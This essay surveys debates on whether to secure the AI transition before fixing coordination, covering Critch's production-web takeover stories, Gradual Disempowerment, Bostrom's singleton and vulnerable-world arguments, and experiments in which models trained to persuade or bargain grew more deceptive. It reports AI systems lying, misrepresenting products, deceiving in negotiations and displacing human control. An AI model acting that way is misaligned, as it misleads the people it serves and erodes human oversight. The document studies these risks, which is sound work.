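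Ord divides the work into *preserving* humanity's potential, which means getting out of immediate danger, and *protecting* it, which means building lasting safeguards against later dangers. Protection would require major changes to norms and institutions, and he thinks people can work on both at once. So Ord only partly supports the transition-first view. He puts safety before reflection, but he doesn't put AI safety before better institutions, and he lists a lack of coordination among the reasons humanity is in danger.

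Readers of the book have also asked whether the phases can happen in order. Worldwide policing against man-made plagues, the kind of control Schmachtenberger warns about, might suppress the free discussion that the Long Reflection needs. Developers of a superintelligence may have to choose some of its values before they build it, so part of the reflection would take place during the dangerous phase. If the AI turned out well, it could help people think so much faster that the reflection might be quite short.

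### Problems besides misalignment

An AI system that does what its developers intend could still leave the world in a bad state. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, argued in 2025 that making the transition go well is a wider mission than AI safety as usually understood. He wants more people to work on the character and welfare of AI systems, their power to persuade, and the danger that a small group will use them to take control. One of his reasons is that hardly anyone works on these problems yet.

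He also expects events to move too fast for ordinary politics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade. The century from 1925 to 2025 brought penicillin, computers, game theory and the atomic bomb. If all of that had happened in ten years, people would have had only months to decide what to do about nuclear weapons, using institutions that worked no faster than before.

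Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives a longer list of problems in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. He includes only those where preparation might change the long-run future durably and dramatically. Misaligned AI remains his main concern, since most of the other problems would no longer matter if AI systems defeated humanity.

Karnofsky next lists imbalances of power. If AI can produce hundreds of years of technical progress in a few months, a country that gets it a few months early could end up hundreds of years ahead of everyone else. Two equally matched countries might agree beforehand to share territory and resources whoever wins, but he doesn't know how anyone would enforce the deal. Another option is to help the better side win, but he thinks people are too drawn to this because they tend to be overconfident about which side is good.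 He also shares Nielsen's worry that dangerous abilities could spread too widely.

Early uses of AI may also have lasting effects. Companies might build strong persuasion tools before they build tools that help people find the truth. Later there may be *digital people*, software minds that deserve rights, and legislators would have to decide whether someone who can make a billion copies of himself gets a billion votes. Norms might last through the transition too. However well or badly a society treats animals beforehand, it may go on treating them that way when it is much more powerful. Karnofsky is less sure about passing laws now. He considers a basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI, but sees no clear reason why it would be easier to pass today than after the jobs have gone. Finally, people may need to limit the pace of change if society can't adapt.

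Misalignment is largely a technical problem, but several of the problems on Karnofsky's list are coordination failures. Sharing power, regulating copies and slowing down all require rivals to agree. But the list calls for particular agreements, most of which would need to be in place by a certain time, even if a supporter of coordination-first might see a longer list as a stronger case for general reform.

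### What the case rests on

The argument for putting this work first depends on several claims, and a reader could accept some of them and reject others.

Supporters claim that the danger is near and specific. If so, work on it can have a deadline and a way to tell whether it is succeeding, both of which critics found missing in the metacrisis. The evidence on timing is mostly the judgement of people who build AI and the recent speed of their progress. There is even less evidence on the size of the danger. In Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, a podcast interview from 2020, the host cites Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, from all causes. *State vs. step risk* argues indirectly that most of the danger probably comes from entering new conditions, because man-made risks are much larger than natural ones and tend to be step risks.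 Nuclear war weakens this inference, since it is man-made but its danger builds up year after year.

They also claim that some outcomes cannot be undone, and Ord explains why in the interview. He pictures humanity's potential as the set of futures it could still choose. Extinction shrinks the set to one, and an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia leaves only a few poor choices. Nobody living afterwards can restore the lost options. This is the most secure of the claims when applied to extinction, but it gives transition-first less support when the permanent loss is political. A constitution that only a large majority can change might preserve an unfair division of power indefinitely, and preventing that could require better institutions before the transition, while people can still negotiate them.

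The third claim is that a civilisation that survived the transition could use AI to deal with general coordination better than we can. Bostrom expects that an aligned superintelligence could advise on the consequences of major decisions and help countries avoid war. That is plausible but untested, and good advice would do little for leaders who didn't trust or want it. This claim matters more than the other two for deciding what to work on first, because someone who agrees that AI is the most urgent danger could still insist on reforming institutions at the same time if they doubt that the survivors would ever do it.

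### Decades of unfinished philosophy

A former cryptography researcher replied to MacAskill that some of the problems on his list may be impossible to solve in time without a pause of several decades in AI development. Knowing how to treat AI systems well requires understanding consciousness, which philosophers have so far failed to explain. Protecting people from AI manipulation may require a theory of what good philosophical reasoning is. AI may also favour concentrated power so strongly that no remedy works. He added that a movement to solve these problems could make a pause harder to get, because its members' careers and reputations would depend on the belief that their solutions were good enough.

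MacAskill also favours slowing down, but he thinks short pauses achieve more for the effort. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the time available, stretching the fastest phase of AI progress from six months to a year is worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is much easier to arrange. He thinks the true returns diminish even faster. In the meantime, people could make progress in other ways, such as using AI systems to work on the hard questions early, requiring AI to obey the law and checking models for hidden loyalties.

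The critic replied that several problems may all have to come out right, which changes the shape of the curve. One of his formulas gives the chance of solving a single problem after a pause of *x* years as 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10). This chance rises from 50% with no pause to 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. For four independent problems of this kind, the chance of solving them all is about 6% with no pause, 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. Lengthening the pause from six months to a year adds only about 1 percentage point, while lengthening it from ten years to twenty adds 27.

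The curve is invented, and nobody knows how many of these problems must have good answers before the transition. Some may be safe to leave open. A government that hasn't settled whether AI systems are conscious can still avoid the worst forms of mistreatment, and it can revise its rules later if it keeps the power to do so. The critic's doubt about AI help is harder to answer. People can check progress in philosophy only by their own judgement, and it may be easier for an AI system to win their approval than to find the truth.

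A pause of several decades would also require enormous coordination. Many countries would have to forgo a technology they each wanted, even as their governments changed. The more someone accepts this objection, the less they can leave coordination for later, although the agreement they need is still about AI.

### A transition without a crossing

Another objection is that there may be no distinct transition to get through. AI could be a normal technology that spreads over decades, as electricity did, while businesses, courts and hospitals learn to use it. Karnofsky considers a version of this view, in which AI brings the same future sooner and people can deal with problems as they arise. He calls it a good starting point but disagrees, because he thinks some early choices about AI would have lasting effects that ordinary progress wouldn't have.

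*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how AI could cause an existential catastrophe without any decisive event. Smaller harms, of the kind people usually classify as ethical or social, could build up until together they pass a critical threshold. On the conventional view, by contrast, a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster.

If AI risk accumulates like this, a danger of 1% a year reaches a total of 20% after about 22 years, the same as the single step in the earlier example. Unlike that step, the danger then continues, and after a century the chance of survival is down to about 37%. Only lowering the yearly danger can help, which better institutions are meant to do. A gradual transition would also give people more time to build them.

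Those who favour getting through the AI transition first reply that a transition doesn't have to be sudden. Bostrom allows that superintelligence may arrive through many small advances and deployments, and models a single launch only because it makes the trade-offs easier to see. Some define a transition by where it leads. If an advanced society can be organised in a way that keeps risk very low, and reaching that point means going through a more dangerous period, then that period is a transition even if it lasts fifty years. This definition keeps the idea of a transition usable but weakens the case for urgency, since fifty years leaves plenty of time for general reform.

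The recent acceleration of AI research is evidence against the view that AI will change things slowly, but mainly within the AI companies. Hospitals and courts could still take decades to change. Some dangers could come sooner. For example, a swarm of agents that can break into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did, is dangerous however slowly everyone else adopts AI. Manipulation and the gradual loss of people's bargaining power depend much more on how widely AI spreads, so the objection that change will be slow is stronger for them.

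## The case that aligned AI would not end harmful competition

The plan to get through the AI transition first and fix coordination afterwards assumes that the two problems can be solved in that order. Some AI researchers doubt this. They argue that competition will determine how carefully people use AI during the transition, and that it will continue after AI systems do what their users want. In Alexander's lake, for example, a fish farmer whose AI system followed his wishes perfectly would still tell it to switch off his filter, so the lake would stay polluted.

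### The production web

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch set out this view in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person, company or machine causing it.

His first story starts with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. It soon turns out to be good enough to manage the staff directly, even when they quarrel. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.

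Automated companies can make deals faster than companies run by people. The automated ones in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One company then produces software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Critch calls the network a *production web* because it can now run without anything from outside companies.

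Each company aims, roughly, to produce as much as possible. Its real goals are hard to know because they lie in the parameters of AI systems that learned whatever business practices worked early on. People benefit at first from very cheap goods, so it is hard to take the companies to court under antitrust law, which is based on harm to consumers. The companies find banks run by people too slow, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they would have checked. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them.

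By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer have any reason to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

Critch then changes the details, but people die out in every version. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. But countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In a much faster version, automated organisations begin covering the Earth with factories by the second year.

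### A pattern that doesn't depend on who takes part

Critch calls the pattern behind these stories a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is robust because it continues after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter much which people, companies or machines carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person hurries to catch up. Different people may lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to leave the group.

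Such a process usually keeps going because some kind of feedback corrects departures from it. In the production web, that feedback is competitive pressure. A company that keeps people in charge loses business until it automates or closes, and if a government shuts down one automated company, another can take its place. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, suggests in a comment (as tkgilbert) that market structure explains more here than the conduct of particular firms. He would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators.

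The pattern extends beyond trade. Critch imagines two countries that each threaten to annihilate any attacker and build an AI system to detect attacks. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies because it either retaliates automatically or misinforms officials who have orders to retaliate. More reliable detectors would make this less likely, but so would a relationship that didn't depend on such threats.

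Critch therefore recommends two kinds of remedy and thinks both are probably necessary. Developers should give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside, and societies should reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he admits that somebody still has to work out what that level is. He also notes that some robust processes are good, and he supports a proposal for private competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

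The stories show how extinction could happen without a villain, but not that it is likely. It also isn't obvious why the companies, which people own at the start, would end up killing their owners.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued this point in a long exchange with Critch. He began by agreeing that the world would be better if people could reach mutually beneficial deals more often. He thought the ability to coordinate mattered in almost any account of existential risk, and that some work on AI should aim to make cooperation easier.

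But he rejected the idea that cooperation is itself the problem. People always cooperate towards some other goal, such as aligning AI or preventing a war, so he would compare improving cooperation with working on that goal directly. For alignment, he found that general improvements in coordination or wisdom usually looked less cost-effective than alignment research, although they also helped with many other problems.

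Christiano also doubted that cooperation is special among the things that make humanity more capable. Better cooperation and better thinking both help people deal with their problems, but both also bring future problems closer, since human activity causes most of them. He guessed that cooperation offers a better trade-off than giving people bigger brains, but a worse one than making the beliefs of people and institutions more accurate. So even if coordination failures cause many dangers, some other general improvement might reduce those dangers with less effort than a coordination-first strategy would.

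Christiano thought that *single-single alignment*, the alignment of one AI system with one user or organisation, would basically resolve the problems in the stories. An aligned company could also be fully automated, trade within the production web and produce about as efficiently as any other. He asked where such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Shareholders need air and water like everyone else, so they would have good reason to tell their company to preserve both.

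In the stories, companies adopt less well-aligned systems because those systems are more capable. Christiano took this as a reason to work on alignment. If researchers found ways to align AI systems while losing less capability, companies would have less reason to compromise on alignment.

He also saw an inconsistency. Critch had argued before that reliability matters so much in decisions to deploy technology that one could almost treat it as the only factor. Yet the companies in Critch's story deploy systems so unreliable that shareholders eventually stop receiving any profits.

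Christiano expected coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems to be much like coordination among people. He therefore thought that improving how existing people and institutions coordinate was generally more valuable than technical research on groups of interacting AI systems.

### Aligned well enough for whom?

Critch agreed that cooperation itself wasn't the problem. He saw the problem as "failing to cooperate on alignment", which would take skill at both cooperation and alignment to solve. He accepted Christiano's comparison with bigger brains and more accurate beliefs, but added that some beliefs about cooperation are self-fulfilling. (Someone convinced that a partner will cheat may cheat first.) He still thought that coordination among AI systems was distinctively connected to existential risk, and that Christiano might be underestimating how much technical research could help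 people coordinate.

Critch said that companies deploy a system once its reliability passes a certain threshold, without trying to make it as reliable as possible. He expected that threshold to be whatever is enough to maintain or increase their competitive advantage. A world economy that keeps people alive might need a higher standard, and no company would gain by being the only one to meet it.

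Which of them is right can depend on how much of the harm falls on a company's own shareholders. Suppose an automated company would cause $10 million of harm a year, and a more careful system would prevent it for $3 million. If $2 million of the harm falls on the shareholders, they won't pay for the system. They will if research brings its cost down to $1 million, which is how Christiano expects progress in alignment to help. But if only $10,000 of the harm falls on the shareholders and the rest on strangers, even the $1 million system isn't worth buying, and the company will cause the harm unless a law or an agreement makes it pay.

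In the second case, the AI system may be perfectly aligned with its users, who don't want to spend the money. Critch's ending can be read this way. Everyone needs oxygen, including shareholders, but aligned AI would not remove the problem that each company destroys only a little of it, just as each fish farm causes only a little of the lake's pollution.

Aligned AI might not make the problem worse, though. People already face pollution problems of this kind, and sometimes solve them. If aligned systems coordinate about as well as people do, as Christiano expects, humanity would face a familiar difficulty, and good AI advisers might help people notice the danger sooner. The remaining worry is Schmachtenberger's, that failures people could survive with weaker technology might be fatal with stronger technology.

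By the end, Critch and Christiano agreed that both alignment and cooperation matter, and Critch stressed that he wasn't asking Christiano to give up alignment research. They still disagreed about what younger researchers should work on and how progress in alignment would affect the timing of deployment. They left the timing question open, partly because so much information about companies' plans is confidential. The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 show that companies sometimes hold a system back, but not what standard a system must meet before its developer will release it.

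### Why institutions serve people

Christiano's question about shareholders assumes that owners can still direct what they own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose that power even if every AI system did what its users asked.

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that all three depend on human work and thought, which favors keeping people alive, educated and fairly content. They think the second reason may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without that dependence. If AI replaces human work, the dependence fades, and votes and strikes lose force too.

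Alexander made a similar point with his example of a coffee plantation. The newer argument covers more of society and explains how a loss of influence in one part spreads to the others.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received roughly 60% of national income for more than a century. Shops sell what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones. AI may be able to do the complex tasks too, in which case workers would no longer receive most of the income and companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

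People might still grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Early wage growth may be misleading, since wages in the paper's simplified model rise as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete.

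Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and one that relies on human police has to consider whether they will obey. States that live on oil income rather than taxes, known as *rentier states*, have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer need to worry about officers and soldiers refusing orders, and it might be able to stop protests before they began.

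Culture has depended on people to believe ideas and pass them on, so a belief that ruins the community that holds it tends to disappear with it. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a belief spreading without human believers. They could also search much faster for messages that exploit people's weaknesses, leaving societies less time to learn to resist them.

Relying on a healthy government to correct a bad economy, or on public opinion to correct a bad government, can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but people now depend on a state that no longer needs them. The companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. All of this can happen without a plot by AI systems, because managers, officials and customers each use AI when it works better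 or costs less, and those who resist lose out to those who don't.

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring how many major decisions AI systems make, requiring human oversight of the most important ones and taxing AI revenue. It also suggests faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. The paper predicts that limits on AI's influence will serve mostly as stopgaps. An expensive limit gives a company a strong reason to find a way around it, and a country that adopts limits alone may fall behind countries that don't. The paper says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

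This gives supporters of fixing coordination first a strong argument about timing. Workers, voters and soldiers have the most bargaining power while others still need them. If they put off reforming institutions until after the transition, they may no longer have the power to insist on it. Still, most of these remedies concern AI. Someone who defines the transition as broadly as Karnofsky does could adopt them all without trying to improve humanity's general ability to coordinate.

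### Doubts about gradual disempowerment

*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, finds that several gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is open to question, since large job losses would come while the people affected could still vote, strike and protest, and a backlash might slow AI progress. Kulveit's group would reply that AI companies will spend part of their growing wealth on preventing a backlash, and that cheap goods and better services may delay one. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

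The link between usefulness and political power is also weaker than the argument requires. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, in part because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens and needs their work. These cases suggest that good institutions can last for some time when one form of a government's dependence on its people weakens, but nobody has evidence about what happens when every form weakens at once.

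Ownership might protect people too, since shareholders in AI companies would receive income without working. *Gradual Disempowerment* counters with the example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is better evidence that people would lose relative power than that they would go extinct, because the aristocrats lost influence but didn't starve.

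Estimates of the danger rest on personal judgement. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance, on top of other AI risks, that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed most of that chance between 2030 and 2040. Later work has mapped the scenario but has not made such estimates firmer. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from capable AI through widespread use and lost jobs to people who can't afford basic needs. It places much of the necessary risk management late on that path, in how society adopts AI and provides for people, which differs from the alignment research that developers do.

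### Models trained to win an audience

Researchers can't experiment on a whole automated economy, but they can test a small part of the argument. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) asked whether language models become less honest when developers train them to win customers, votes or attention.

The researchers used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and a different 1,024 for testing. Another language model played the audience of 20 simulated people, each with a different biography.

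A model wrote two versions of each message, and each audience member gave their thoughts on both and picked a favourite. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the version most of them preferred. In the second, called text feedback, it also learned to predict those thoughts. The models had instructions to stay truthful. A separate model, GPT-4o, then checked the test messages for five kinds of harmful content.

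The trained models usually became more persuasive. With text feedback, they beat their untrained versions about 53% of the time in sales, 54% in elections and 55% on social media. A rate of 50% would mean no improvement. The table shows the share of messages with each kind of harmful content before and after training.

| Harmful content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
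| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten figures rose. In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, a model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the reported number was 78.

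El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as a 188.6% rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, which amounts to about 31 more false posts in every 1,000. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 14%, or about 3 more pitches in every 1,000. Small rates can still matter when companies send millions of messages. Whether more populist rhetoric counts as harm is a matter of opinion, as El and Zou partly concede when they write that populism can express genuine public feeling.

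The persuasive gains also appeared with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The rise in harmful content was less robust. The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation and populism again increased, by 18% and 19% on average, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6%.

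### From sales pitches to economies

The experiment leaves out much of what keeps real sellers honest. The simulated customers never received the product, so they couldn't discover a lie, return the watch case or warn anyone else. El and Zou note that real users might punish invented claims. Courts and rival sellers might too.

It also does not isolate the effect of competition. During training, the two messages came from the same model, so a monopolist trying to sell more could have produced the same result. A better test would compare the same model with and without rivals, as *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) does with 12 leading models.

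None of the follow-up studies exactly replicates *Moloch's Bargain*, but related experiments have produced mixed results. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Untrained models that had more information than the other side often misled it, yet got the worse share of the deal. Training the models for profit made them better at bargaining and less honest. When both sides received this training, they settled into aggressive bargaining rather than learning to split the gains. This favoured the seller and left the two sides with less in total than before.

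*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that AI agents bidding against each other deceived by default. When explicitly permitted to deceive, they put more deception into their bids but didn't win more often. Competition may therefore reward moderate lying, which would be harder for customers and regulators to catch.

These results bear on the dispute between Critch and Christiano. El and Zou told their models to be truthful, and the models lied more often anyway, so better alignment methods could have prevented some of the harm. But a seller who profits from false claims has little reason to pay for such methods, which is what we would expect from Critch's threshold.

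An AI provider can sometimes impose a higher standard on competitors. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system rejected the job, though it had no comparable block on sales or social media content. A rule like this binds all of the provider's customers without any agreement among the candidates. It can't bind a candidate who downloads an open-weight model, which is the kind El and Zou used for their main election experiment.

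## The case for a single authority, and the defence of competition

Some writers think rules like OpenAI's block on election training will always have gaps until a single power has authority over every competitor. They think superintelligent AI could create such a power, so a successful AI transition would also solve the general coordination problem. Their critics fear that a power strong enough to end every multipolar trap could also rule badly forever.

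### Alexander's Gardener

Alexander counts governments among the things that limit the traps, but politicians and officials also compete for votes, promotions and donations. An absolute monarch might escape this competition because he has no rivals left, but everyone would then depend on his whims. Alexander sees a hard trade-off between a single planner, with whom "you risk Stalin", and no central authority, which leaves you with every trap that competition can produce.

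He overstates how free monarchs are from competition. A dictator needs generals, police and tax collectors, and must keep them loyal or lose power to someone who will pay them better. A dictator still competes for support, but from fewer people than an elected leader does.

One well-run country wouldn't be safe either. It could ban research on engineered diseases and advanced AI, but its neighbours might not. They could overtake its economy, invade it, or release a disease that crossed its border. It could spend more and more on defence, or give up the values it was trying to protect. Alexander concludes that only a Gardener with no competitors outside its control could keep human values safe.

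He thinks a superintelligence could do this. If recursive self-improvement is fast enough, one system might get so far ahead that it could stop any rival from arising. He expects disaster if several systems become superintelligent at the same time. A machine Gardener wouldn't need generals, so it wouldn't have to bargain with them as a human dictator does, but there would also be nobody to refuse its orders.

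### One decision-maker, many forms

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses a more neutral name, *singleton*, for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and who holds which territory.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge. It could also be something other than a government, such as a set of basic values that all advanced cultures came to hold and act on together. Another possibility is a moral code that tells people to favour others who follow it. Once enough people followed it, outsiders would lose by staying out, and self-interest could spread the code to everyone.

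A singleton could leave most of life alone. It might contain many groups with different aims, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine version might only guarantee security, so unobtrusively that people hardly noticed it. But every singleton would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as preventing arms races or stopping a scramble for space from using up shared resources.

Bostrom thought that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from small bands to nation states and international bodies. This trend is weak evidence. If Schmachtenberger is right that earlier groups learned to cooperate in order to beat other groups, the trend could stop before producing a group with no rivals.

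### Black balls

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a reason why humanity might need something close to a singleton. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

He illustrates this with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Physicists could hardly persuade their colleagues to keep quiet without explaining why, and if a government banned nuclear physics, students would try to guess the reason. Once the method was known, a few people among millions would use it, out of hatred, for ransom, or just to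 see what happened.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world also can't reliably solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and while many act out of self-interest, a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

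| Bostrom's name | What makes the world vulnerable | What might protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (Type-1) | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Policing that stops nearly every attempt, in every country |
| Safe first strike (Type-2a) | Powerful states or companies gain by risking or causing a catastrophe | Global governance |
| Worse global warming (Type-2b) | Many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to a catastrophe | Global governance, with ordinary law enforcement |
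| Surprising strangelets (Type-0) | A technology has a hidden danger that its users don't expect | Caution by the first users, if nobody careless follows them |

Alexander's polluted lake is a small version of Bostrom's category "worse global warming", and Bostrom places a race to superintelligence under "safe first strike". His category "surprising strangelets", named after a hypothetical physics experiment that accidentally destroys the planet, shows a limit of the case for central authority. Even perfectly coordinated people would run the experiment if they didn't know the danger, so a world government would prevent the accident only if it also understood the danger better.

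### Why he turns to policing and world governance

Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds them insufficient. Stopping all invention is hardly realistic, and he thinks doing so would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently.

Improving people's motives would do little to protect against weapons that are easy to make. Suppose 10,000 people would each carry out one attack, and the number of attacks needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Halving the number of attackers would prevent devastation only if more than 5,000 attacks were needed, which has a probability of about 7.5%. Bostrom similarly suggests that halving the group might cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

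That leaves very effective policing. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

Policing at home would not be enough. A fatal attack could begin in a country that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because it valued their privacy. Surveillance also doesn't stop governments from attacking one another, and may help them to mobilise for war. So Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require global governance as well.

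Bostrom doubts that the world could wait until a black ball appeared before acting. The superpowers disarmed only partly after decades under the threat of nuclear war, while a blogger could publish a deadly recipe in an afternoon. Governments could build the surveillance system in advance and hold it in reserve, but he admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who took control of the system.

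In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He gives no overall verdict on mass surveillance or world government. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, criticises him for offering a one-size-fits-all antidote, but a commenter rightly answered that he goes on to discuss the downsides. His argument supports central power only to the extent that the hypothesis is probable, and he doesn't put a number on that probability.

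### A mistake nobody could correct

Bostrom explains in his earlier paper why a world tyranny could be as irreversible as extinction. If one country adopts a ruinous system today, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and its reformers can point to somewhere better. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections, because there would be no outside world. With good enough surveillance and mind control, it might last forever.

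Suppose any government has a 0.5% chance each year of falling to a tyrant. If there are many separate states, and each one that has fallen has a 2% chance each year of recovering, about a fifth of them will be tyrannies in the long run. If there is instead one world state that can't recover, it has a 39% chance of becoming a tyranny within a century and a 63% chance within two. These figures are invented, and a world state might be much better protected than today's governments. But its yearly risk would still have to keep falling, as Ord's existential security requires.

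A permanent tyranny also differs from a disaster in that humanity could not recover from it. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity would be worse, as a share of the population, than both world wars and the 1918 flu combined, but the survivors could rebuild. To justify a singleton, someone who cares mainly about the long-run future would therefore need to believe that a black ball would probably cause extinction or permanent collapse. Bostrom mentions a stronger version of his hypothesis along these lines, but his paper mostly uses the weaker one.

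Dispersed power can also lead to tyranny, because the winner of a race to superintelligence might impose it on everybody else. Bostrom suggests that a singleton formed by agreement beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. He also argues that a careful surveillance project, begun in calm times, might prevent a worse one that a government would otherwise build in a panic. But governments have often made this kind of argument for emergency powers, and few people trust their rivals to run such a project carefully.

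### Wanting to be the Gardener

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shares many of the fears about AI that lead people to want a Gardener, but the wish worries him. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he reads Alexander as willing to accept a substantial risk of a Stalin. He sees something similar in Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who thinks somebody will have to use AI to stop everyone else from building a deadly one. Yudkowsky's example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is burning all the GPUs, the chips AI runs on. Carlsmith asks what else a group with that much power could do.

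Carlsmith mainly criticises a simplified picture of the world as agents with different goals competing for power. In that picture, any sufficiently capable agent would take over the universe, and an AI that does so is bad only because it has the wrong goals. He thinks this makes it easy to forget what people have learned about power from history. Some of those who tried to plan an economy or design a perfect city did great harm, and Stalin's rule is an extreme example. Individual rights, open societies, and checks and balances are partly responses to such experiences.

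He also questions whether a Gardener is "the only way" to protect human values. That depends on how much of an advantage ruthlessness gives, how well superhuman minds could cooperate without a ruler, and what those minds want. For example, someone who already owns a thousand planets may gain so little from another that it isn't worth fighting for.

Carlsmith supports control in some cases. He thinks it should be illegal to build bioweapons in a basement, and he is happy for governments to regulate nuclear weapons. If the same reasoning applies to AI, he thinks we should accept its conclusion. He treats Bostrom's vulnerable world as a special case, since by definition it ends in catastrophe unless people establish much stronger control. This doesn't refute Bostrom's conditional argument, but anyone who wants a singleton still has to show that we live in such a world.

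### What competition is good for

In arguing for a singleton, Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson's model of a wasteful space race, but Hanson himself is much less keen on central power. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making civilisation steadily easier to destroy and warns against relying too heavily on governance. He admires Bostrom's work but notes that Bostrom has for years pointed to future problems where more governance could help.

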